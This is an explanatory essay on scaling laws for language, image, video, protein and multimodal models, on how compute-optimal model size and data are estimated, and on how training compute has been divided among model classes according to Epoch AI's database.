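Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to predict larger ones. Researchers have since fitted similar formulas to models of images, video, sound and proteins. A good scaling law shows how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data for one kind of model, but not how much compute that kind should get.

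### The loss formula and the best split

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

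The most widely used formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of training runs.

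With a fixed budget C = 6ND, more parameters mean fewer tokens, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1 per cent more data. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G × (C/6)^a and D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

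where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents a and b add up to 1. If the data term shrinks slowly (a small β), a is small and b is large, so most of any increase in the budget should go into data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These give a = 0.513 and G = 0.12. For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, the model with the lowest predicted loss then has 96 billion parameters and trains on 1.74 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. That loss is 1.960 nats, of which 1.817 would remain no matter how large the budget.

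The loss changes little near the optimum. A model with half the optimal number of parameters and twice the optimal amount of data would reach a loss of 1.964 nats, which the optimal split could achieve with about 15 per cent less compute. This is partly why it is practical for developers to train small models far longer than the formula's optimum.

When compute is split optimally, the reducible loss, L − E, falls as C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β). Here γ is 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes this loss exponent, which describes how much more compute helps, from the allocation exponent a, which describes how to split the compute. The paper also recounts the best-known success of a loss curve, OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with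 at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

To see what the allocation exponent does, suppose that three classes have the same best split at 10²⁴ FLOP and the budget then grows a hundredfold:

| Exponent a | Parameters at 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (needs more data) | 530 billion | 32 trillion | 60 |
| 0.51 (the fit above) | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 |
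| 0.73 (needs larger models) | 2.8 trillion | 6.0 trillion | 2 |

The comparison assumes that all three models start from the same training compute. In practice, G also differs between classes, so the exponent alone does not determine a compute budget.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the re-fits

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best size for a language model grows as training compute raised to the power 0.73. They concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little data and stop well before the loss levels off. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model over five times as large on less than twice as much data.

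*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates these results as formulas in FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they give 1.2 trillion parameters and 139 billion tokens, or about one token for every nine parameters. Under the loss formula with the corrected constants above, the best split between parameters and tokens would reach the same loss with about an eighth of the compute. The waste is probably greater, because the few runs Besiroglu and colleagues examined with so little data had higher losses than that formula predicts.

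In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent a in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each level of compute from all the training curves gave 0.50. Comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49, and fitting the loss formula to all the runs gave 0.46. Their results suggested a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, confirmed the prediction at a much larger scale than the runs used for the fit.

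Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, so the losses they recorded partway through were too high and made short training look worse than it is.

Later, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a more mundane cause. Kaplan's team had left the embeddings, the table that turns each word or piece of a word into numbers, out of its parameter counts. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings add only about 1 per cent to a model with 10 billion other parameters, but they double the size of one with 10 million. Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, so many were small enough for the omission to distort the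 trend. Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's law with Kaplan's model sizes and way of counting, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and traced it to uncounted compute in the last layer, a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and optimizer settings that were not tuned at each scale. The last layer scores every entry in the vocabulary, so the first cause overlaps with the embedding explanation. After they corrected all three, their result agreed closely with Chinchilla's. They also found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential, contrary to DeepMind's explanation.

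Chinchilla's analysis also had an error. Its fitted loss formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. DeepMind had also reported a confidence interval for the exponent *a* that was so narrow it would have taken about 600,000 runs to justify. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, with a standard error of 0.02 on *a*.

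The ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15 per cent from those implied by the models' dimensions, but that the ratio stays near 20 with either set of counts. They also distorted the counts deliberately. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the ratio but left it steady across compute budgets, while adding or subtracting a constant made it rise or fall with the budget. Leaving out embeddings is roughly like subtracting a constant, which supports Pearce and Song's account.

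There is more doubt about very large budgets. The formula adds the two terms, so it assumes that the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 runs and found that the formula errs by several per cent where a model has very little or very much data for its size. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

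L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The condition for the best split stays the same, because raising a positive sum to a positive power doesn't change where its minimum is. But the fitted constants change, and at the compute of today's largest models the two formulas give ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100. The fit is based on runs of at most about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the 20-to-1 rule is well supported up to about Chinchilla's size but much less certain for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

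### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) soon extended the work beyond text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained the same kind of transformer to predict the next token in images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. The image models ranged from about 10,000 to around a billion parameters and read pictures of 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels, with one token for each colour value of each pixel. The video models read clips of 16 frames that a separate network had compressed into 4,096 tokens. A program generated the mathematics problems, which the models read one character at a time.

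In each case the loss fell along a power law towards a constant. The allocation exponent a lay between 0.64 and 0.75, close to Kaplan's 0.73 for language, and Henighan and colleagues called it nearly universal. But the same exponent doesn't mean the same split. Their fitted formulas give very different models for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP:

| Kind of data | Exponent a | Best number of parameters | Tokens per parameter |
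|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Kaplan's fit) | 0.73 | 1.4 billion | 8 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.64 | 340 million | 140 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.65 | 230 million | 320 |
| Images with captions (caption first) | 0.70 | 290 million | 200 |
| Video | 0.71 | 340 million | 150 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 120 million | 1,200 |

Part of the difference comes from the units, since a single colour value or character contains much less information than a piece of a word, so a model needs more of them. The language row is also affected by Kaplan's bias. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives 850 million parameters and 23 tokens per parameter at this budget, which is still far from the other rows.

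The exponents of about 0.7 probably share some of Kaplan's errors, since Henighan and colleagues counted parameters in the same way and worked at a similar scale. Embeddings can't fully explain the exponents, though, because a pixel has only 256 possible values per colour. This makes the embedding table much smaller than for text, even with entries for each position in the picture. The team also found that two of their trends contradicted each other when extended far enough, because the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss that the corresponding amount of data allowed. One of the trends had to bend, and they suggested that the balance between model size and data might change when it did.

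### Diffusion models, proteins and robots

Most current image and video generators, like Movie Gen Video, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), the report on an open video model, applies Chinchilla's method to them. The model's developers trained seven sizes of diffusion transformer, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and read the best size for each budget from the points where the training curves of neighbouring sizes cross. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) started from a law for language models and found that its predictions improved once the batch size and learning rate suited each model and budget. It also reports that the loss hardly changes near the best size, as with language models. Older vision transformers, which classify images, improved steadily up to about 2 billion parameters as both size and data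 grew, according to the review of earlier work in *NaViL* (2025), but this doesn't show how to divide compute between the two.

The evidence conflicts for protein models, which treat the amino acids in a protein as text. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) found that the best model size grows more slowly than the budget and that the training loss reaches a plateau. The first result is unremarkable, since it holds for every class with an exponent below 1, including language. The paper's more surprising result is that a model with 35 million parameters, after one pass over a reduced dataset, predicted proteins about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, citing studies in which the loss closely follows a power law and models still seem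 undertrained well past the optimum for language. Because studies disagree this much about whether scale helps, protein scaling laws are not a reliable basis for planning a large run.

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) combined results from 327 papers and found that robot performance follows power laws in data, model size and compute, and improves faster with scale than performance on language tasks. The study measured success at tasks that differ from paper to paper, whereas the other laws in this section predict loss. Published results probably also overrepresent cases where scaling worked. The study supports the view that robot models improve with scale, but it doesn't show how to divide a compute budget.

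### Whether images need more data than text

Many leading models are now trained on text, images and sound together from the start, which is called native multimodal training. All the data must then share one set of parameters. If images need a different ratio of data to parameters than text does, no single split of compute between data and parameters is best for both.

Three groups tested this in 2026. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, from Meta and New York University, trained models that predict text token by token and generate images by diffusion. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gave their models images to read but measured the loss only on text, including the text that accompanied the images. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws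 for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with models that predict text, image and audio tokens. The exponent a, the rate at which the best model size grows with compute, came out as follows:

| Study | Type of model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 | dense, separate models | 0.73 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Tong and colleagues, 2026 | dense | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Tong and colleagues, 2026 | mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.36 |
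| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | mixture of experts | about 0.65 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026 | mixture of experts | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only Tong and colleagues found that images clearly need more data. They calculate that the ratio of image data to text data in a dense model should be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at one billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. The same arithmetic with their exponents for mixture-of-experts models gives a ratio only about 10 times as high at a trillion active parameters, mainly because text needs more data in such models. The figure for images hardly changes. Shukor and colleagues reported something similar in 2025. Khandelwal and colleagues quote a nearly balanced exponent of 0.53 from their dense models, while *NaViL* describes their mixture-of-experts models as gaining more from extra tokens than from extra active parameters.

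The exponent for text alone ranges from 0.41 to 0.73 across these studies, a much wider spread than any of them found between text and images, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than the absolute values. Much of the spread may again come from whether embeddings are counted. *More Than Seeing*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), leaves them out and reports 0.65. Khandelwal and colleagues include them and report 0.50, and with a vocabulary of about 266,000 entries, embeddings make up nearly half of their smallest model. The estimation method also matters. The same runs in *More Than Seeing* give 0.65 when the researchers compare models at fixed budgets and 0.58 when they follow the lowest training curve.

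Tong's finding that images need more data than text stands out, probably because of the task. A model that generates images has to learn fine visual detail, whereas one that only takes them as input can ignore detail that doesn't help with the text. But Khandelwal's models also generate images, as tokens, and don't show this greater need for data, so diffusion or the choice of image encoder may be responsible. Whether images need more data than text seems to depend on the model's design, and nobody has tested this at the scale of the largest runs.

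Audio appears to favour larger models. Khandelwal and colleagues found an exponent of 0.62 for audio, though they also cite an earlier study of dense models that found 0.37.

### When kinds of data help and when they compete

Training on two kinds of data can lower the loss on both if they share structure, or raise it if they compete for the same parameters. In 2023 Aghajanyan and colleagues combined the laws for separate kinds of data and added a term for this interaction. Khandelwal and colleagues extended the approach to three kinds, with separate effects in each direction. They replace N in the loss formula with an effective number of parameters:

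N_eff = N × exp(c × (1 − h))

Here h is the share of training tokens of a given kind, and c is a fitted constant, which is negative for text, images and audio. When text makes up 10 per cent of the mixture, the model performs on text as if it had 66 per cent of its parameters. The equivalent figure is 47 per cent for images and 19 per cent for audio. A similar correction applies to the number of tokens. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens has the same effect on the text loss as removing about 50 billion text tokens. Adding audio tokens has no clear effect on the loss for text or images.

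Wu and colleagues got a more favourable result for text. Their models needed 4.7 per cent more total compute to reach the text loss of a text-only model when multimodal data equal to 10 per cent of the text tokens was added, and 16.9 per cent more when the figure was 30 per cent. Both increases are smaller than the share of data added, so the multimodal data replaced some of the text training. A further fit by Khandelwal and colleagues makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because it separates understanding images from generating them. Text helped their models to understand images but interfered with generating them, and Wu's models never generate images.

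In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the images themselves matter. They trained pairs of models on identical text, but for one model in each pair they replaced every image with blank padding of the same length. On plain text, the losses differed by at most 0.13 per cent. On text that accompanied images, the models trained without images did worse, and the gap grew from 3.4 per cent at the smallest budget to 8.1 per cent at the largest.

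Tong and colleagues found that adding video without captions to the training data left a model's prediction of web text as good as before or slightly better, whereas adding captioned images made it worse. They attribute the decline to the difference in style between captions and ordinary web text. The comparison favors mixed training, because the mixed models trained on the same 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data, using about twice the compute.

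Scarce data limits these mixtures too. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that repeating image data adds at most as much as one pass over fresh data, and repeating audio at most as much as 1.8 passes. For example, five passes over 5 billion image tokens are worth about 10 billion fresh tokens. Earlier work found that models can train on the same text for up to four passes with little loss, but mixture-of-experts models seem to overfit faster, so the type of model may partly explain the difference.

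### From a scaling law to a budget

A company can't reliably decide which class of model should get the most compute by comparing the steepness of its scaling laws for text, images and video. Henighan and colleagues report loss exponents of 0.10 to 0.19 for images and 0.048 for language, but the language fit has no constant E, so its exponent describes the whole loss, while the image exponents describe only the reducible part. Even if the formulas matched, the losses would be in different units.

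Comparisons of loss depend on the unit. For the 2020 image models, the irreducible loss per token is 3.1 nats for pictures of 8 × 8 pixels and 2.2 for pictures of 32 × 32, so the larger pictures look easier to predict. But the loss per picture is about 600 nats for the smaller size and 6,800 for the larger, which makes the larger pictures look 11 times as hard. For diffusion models, the loss is the squared error in removing noise, which isn't measured in nats.

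Some nats of information are more useful than others. Henighan and colleagues estimated that a caption and its 32 × 32 picture share about 8 nats, the equivalent of two or three words. Nearly all of the thousands of nats in such a picture concern details that the caption doesn't mention. A model can also become more useful with size after its loss has levelled off. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs, larger models classified them better even where the original loss had almost stopped falling.

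Scaling laws still have a place in the decision, because they show how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a company can put a price w on a fall of one nat in each class. It should then move compute between classes until one more FLOP earns the same in each, which happens when

w × γ × (L − E) / C

is equal across them. Take two classes with identical laws and γ = 0.178. If a nat is worth the same in both, each gets half the compute. If it is worth ten times as much in one, that class should get about seven times as much compute as the other. The prices largely determine the answer, and they have to come from customers, research goals or guesswork.

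Developers who train one model on several kinds of data have to choose how much weight to give each kind, because they combine the losses into one number. Henighan and colleagues gave the image loss nine times the weight of the text loss, and Tong and colleagues gave it three times, because training worked well with those weights. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of a model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, with equal weights for the text, image and audio losses. Under their law, the best mixture is 9.7 trillion tokens of text, 2.6 passes over a trillion image tokens and 5.3 passes over 500 billion audio tokens. Elsewhere they advise against more than about two passes over images or audio, but the example goes well beyond that for audio because equal weights make a small gain in audio worth as much as the same gain in text. A company that earned most of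 its money from text would choose other weights and get a different mixture from the same law.

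## How training compute has been divided among language, vision and other models

Developers have divided training compute among classes of model on grounds other than scaling laws, which don't determine how much each class should get. Their choices have changed a great deal. In 2019, game-playing systems accounted for over half of the recorded training compute of that year's notable models. Language models accounted for about 90 per cent in 2022, and multimodal models, which handle text together with images or sound, accounted for about 95 per cent in the first nine months of 2025.

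### Growth rates up to 2022

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate growth trend to each class, using milestone models from 2009 onwards. They calculated the intervals by refitting each trend to 1,000 random resamples of the models, with every compute estimate multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates.

| Class | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
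|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 | −4.1 to 35.5 |
| All others | 19 | 6.8 | 5.8 to 8.2 |

Training compute grew quickly for both vision and language models. Even the slowest rate in either interval, a doubling every 7.4 months, would roughly triple compute each year. Language probably grew faster, but the data are also compatible with equal growth. The two intervals overlap between 5.1 and 6.2 months, though overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal. A rough test is to convert the doubling times to growth rates (0.60 OOM a year for vision and 0.75 for language) and treat the intervals as ordinary margins of error. The difference is then 0.15 OOM a year, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.03 to 0.34, which includes zero.

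A difference of 0.15 OOM a year would be important if real, because it compounds to a factor of about 30 in ten years. Either way, the language trend ended at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, already well above the vision trend's 6 × 10²¹.

For games, the growth rate could be anything from zero to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. The interval for the doubling time in months looks absurd because zero growth gives an infinite doubling time and a slight decline gives a negative one. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the data may be too sparse, that different games may follow different scaling laws, or that nobody advanced the field systematically.

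Some estimates for games have also changed since the 2022 paper. It cites a comparison in which GPT-3 took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017. That implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less. The trend is based on only 13 models, so one correction of that size can change it.

### How language pulled ahead of vision

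Epoch AI describes the largest vision and language models as similar in training compute before 2020, after which language models grew rapidly and standalone vision models never caught up. Its figures give these record-holders since 2010:

| End of | Largest language model so far (FLOP) | Largest vision model so far (FLOP) | Language ÷ vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RNN LM, 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | Google's feature learner, 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.09 |
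| 2014 | SNM-skip, 3.0 × 10²⁰ | VGG16, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 25 |
| 2016 | GNMT, 6.6 × 10²¹ | NASv3, 2.2 × 10²¹ | 3 |
| 2018 | GNMT, 6.6 × 10²¹ | ResNeXt-101, 8.7 × 10²¹ | 0.8 |
| 2019 | T5-11B, 3.3 × 10²² | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² | 12 |
| 2022 | Minerva, 2.7 × 10²⁴ | CoCa, 7.3 × 10²² | 37 |
| 2023 | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10²⁵ | ViT-22B, 1.9 × 10²³ | 53 |
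| 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Movie Gen Video, 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 24 |

From 2016 to 2019, the largest language and vision models used roughly similar amounts of training compute. Earlier in the 2010s, the gap ranged from 11 times in favour of vision to 25 times in favour of language, because a single unusual project could set the record. Since 2020, the largest language models have used at least 12 times as much compute as the largest vision models.

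The gap persisted even when a developer set out to build a very large vision model. Google's language model PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in April 2022. Google's ViT-22B, presented ten months later, used about a thirteenth as much. Meta's Movie Gen Video, from October 2024, used a 24th of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released in July. The recounts given earlier for ViT-22B and Movie Gen Video would roughly halve both gaps.

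Part of the gap depends on what counts as a vision model. Epoch AI classifies image generators separately, so the vision column excludes Parti, a Google text-to-image model from June 2022 that was trained with 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting Parti as a vision model would lower the ratio from 37 to 5 at the end of 2022 and from 53 to 20 at the end of 2023.

### The largest model in each class

Epoch AI's list by class ends in September 2025, so a larger specialised model may have appeared since. Every row of the table except the first excludes models that are also labelled as language models.

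| Class | Largest model with known compute | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Language alone | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Video | Movie Gen Video (Meta) | October 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Biology | ESM3 98B (EvolutionaryScale) | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Image generation | Parti (Google) | June 2022 | 5.1 × 10²³ |
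| Image recognition | ViT-22B (Google) | February 2023 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Games | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Robotics | Helix (Figure AI) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² |
| Speech | ContextNet + Noisy Student (Google) | January 2020 | 8.2 × 10²¹ |

GPT-6 Astra has since taken the overall record, with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Our World in Data's figures.

When it appeared, AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had over three times the training compute of any language model. Six years later it was still the largest game-playing system on the list. The training compute record for speech was almost as old. Developers who want a model to understand speech can now train a multimodal one, and Grok 4 has the speech label too.

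The robotics figure comes from a separate Epoch AI list of models that control robot arms and hands. According to the accompanying text, the largest of them used about 1 per cent of the compute of frontier models in other domains. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own numbers. Helix, a robotics model released in the same week as xAI's Grok 3, used about 0.025 per cent of Grok 3's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 1 per cent may be an average over earlier years, or a comparison with fields such as video and biology.

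Even Helix's total probably overstates the compute used for robot-specific training, because Figure AI built Helix around an existing open model with 7 billion parameters that processes text and images. Physical Intelligence's robot models π0 and π0.5 are both listed at 6.1 × 10²², which makes sense if most of the compute went into the model they were both built on.

Commercial secrecy affects compute data for some classes of model more than others. Epoch AI warns in *Large-Scale AI Models* that a list restricted to models with known compute leaves out important ones, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora. Movie Gen Video therefore holds the training compute record for video models partly because Meta published its details.

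### Four ways to measure a share

A class's share of training compute can be measured by its largest model, its median model, its number of models or its total FLOP, and these measures give quite different results. The table shows all four for the 54 notable models from 2024 that have a compute figure in Epoch AI's list. Each model appears once. Models that combine text with images or sound count as multimodal, except robot controllers, which count as robotics.

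| Class, 2024 | Models | Median (FLOP) | Largest (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language alone | 30 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 60% |
| Multimodal | 15 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 39% |
| Image and video alone | 2 | 8 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
| Biology | 3 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Robotics | 3 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.04% |
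| Weather | 1 | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.0002% |

The list has twice as many language models as multimodal models, but the median multimodal model used more training compute. The largest language model, Llama 3.1-405B, and the largest multimodal model, GPT-4o, have the same estimated compute. Image, video, biology, robotics and weather models together make up a sixth of the list but used less than 1 per cent of the total compute.

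The largest model in a class shows how far developers have pushed that class, the number of models shows roughly where researchers are active, and only the total compute indicates how developers divided it. The count also depends heavily on which models are listed, and the cost test in Epoch AI's rules favours large language models over small biology models. In the full database, which includes models not classed as notable, language makes up 47 per cent of models, biology 12 and vision 11, according to *70 Years of AI*, a student project by Malik.

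A different weakness of the total is that it depends heavily on a few very large runs. The five largest in 2024 account for 41 per cent of the year's compute. Even estimates that Epoch AI is confident in can be off by a factor of 3. The multimodal share would fall from 39 to 35 per cent if GPT-4o used a third of its listed compute, and rise to 49 per cent if it used three times the listed amount.

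The small share for image and video is more robust. For it to reach 10 per cent, the list would have to be missing about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of image and video training in 2024, which is 27 times the compute of Movie Gen Video and more than that of any model on the list that year. Sora and its competitors could have used several times as much compute as Movie Gen Video, and the share would still be small.

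Applying the same classification to other years gives the division of recorded compute over time:

| Share of total FLOP | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language alone | 36% | 92% | 60% | 5% |
| Multimodal | 0 | 2% | 39% | 95% |
| Image and video alone | 8% | 5% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Games | 56% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
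| Number of models | 38 | 59 | 54 | 22 |

Almost all of the games share in 2019 comes from two projects, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2. Language models already made up 24 of the 38 models that year. Shares by number and by compute differed even more in 2025, when 12 of the 22 models were text-only but three multimodal models (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4) used nearly nine tenths of the compute. The zeros in the last column mean only that the list had no such model with a compute figure, and notable models often take time to qualify.

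### Models with several labels

These tables put each model in one class, but a record in Epoch AI's database can have any number of domains. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain* (2025) counts a model once under each of its domains, so the counts add up to more than the number of models.

The effect is much larger for compute. Vision's share of the 2024 total is 36 per cent if every model labelled as vision counts in full, but 0.4 per cent if only those without text count. Under the first rule, language's share is 99 per cent, so the two shares add up to well over 100 per cent.

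The labels are not entirely consistent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts images and video, is labeled "language" and "multimodal" but not "vision". NVIDIA's three NVLM models, which read text and images, are labeled "vision" and "language" but not "multimodal". Selecting models by a single label will therefore miss some relevant models.

The best method would be to split each model's compute among the kinds of data it trained on. When all the data pass through the same parameters, as in native multimodal training, each kind's share of the tokens is a good approximation to its share of the compute. But developers of the largest models rarely publish the token shares.

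### Borrowed compute

Developers often build a new model from an existing one, called the base model. Epoch AI's rule is to include the base model's training compute in the new model's figure, so adding up the entries counts that compute again for every model built from the same base.

Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Four models built on it are listed with the same figure. One is LLaVA-OV-72B, a model from ByteDance and several universities that answers questions about images, and the others are NVIDIA's NVLM-X, NVLM-H and NVLM-D. ByteDance and its partners combined Qwen2-72B with an image encoder, and NVIDIA used the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Adding the five figures gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this counts one large training run five times, and the four later models each added much less compute.

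Removing the four copies lowers the multimodal share for 2024 only from 39 to 37 per cent, because the biggest models account for most of the total. But it also removes the largest model in Epoch AI's vision series, LLaVA-OV-72B, which has nearly twice the compute of Movie Gen Video. Almost all of LLaVA-OV-72B's compute went into training Qwen2-72B on text. Its image encoder, SigLIP, took 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a six-hundredth of the model's total.

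The distortion is bigger in 2022 because PaLM's training is counted four times. Google made Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM by training PaLM further, and each model's listed figure includes PaLM's original training. The four models are listed at 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and together make up 55 per cent of the year's recorded compute. Counting the shared training once cuts the year's total by 40 per cent. It also lowers language models' share from 92 to 86 per cent and raises the share of image and video models from 5 to 9 per cent.

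Subtracting the base model's compute from that of every derived model wouldn't reliably correct for this, because Epoch AI hasn't applied its rule uniformly. For example, DeepMind built Flamingo, a model that describes images, on top of Chinchilla. Epoch AI lists Flamingo at 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Chinchilla at 5.8 × 10²³, so Flamingo's figure can't include Chinchilla's compute, and subtracting it would leave a negative number. The database names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 records, but someone still has to check whether each compute figure includes the base model.

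### Why the gap opened and stayed

Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of language models to the success of the transformer, and the timing supports this. GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. No language model on the list used more training compute until July 2019. The record then rose 47-fold in ten months, and every record-setting model, from RoBERTa to GPT-3, was a transformer. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, so it can make good use of many chips.

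Vision researchers also adopted the transformer, so it can't explain why vision models stayed behind language models in training compute. Google presented a large vision transformer in October 2020, and ViT-22B has the same basic design as a language model.

Another explanation is that text is plentiful and needs no labels, because a language model learns to predict the next word, which the text already contains. Image classifiers traditionally needed a person or software to label each picture. This difference probably helped language models scale first, but it doesn't explain why PaLM used more compute than ViT-22B. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens and ViT-22B on 2.9 trillion, counting repeats. Google had enough image data to train a larger vision model but chose not to. PaLM used more compute because it had 540 billion parameters, 25 times as many as ViT-22B.

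Larger vision models were most likely not worth the money. After ViT-22B, several of the best-known vision models were far smaller. Meta's Segment Anything, which outlines objects in pictures, took 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 24th of ViT-22B's compute. SigLIP took even less, yet it was good enough to process images for a 72-billion-parameter model. Image generation is less clear, because Parti and DALL·E 2 used a lot of compute. But Stable Diffusion became one of the most widely used generators with 5.0 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of Parti's compute, and the estimate for its third version is the same.

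Robotics fits this explanation in part. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that robot developers use small language and image models because these already handle the tasks robots need them for, such as parsing commands. The developers concentrate on scaling their own models with their own data. Epoch AI also doubts that compute is holding back robot manipulation. Robots still lack dexterity and generality, however, so the problem isn't solved. Compute is probably low because nobody knows how to use more of it to improve robots without more data from robots.

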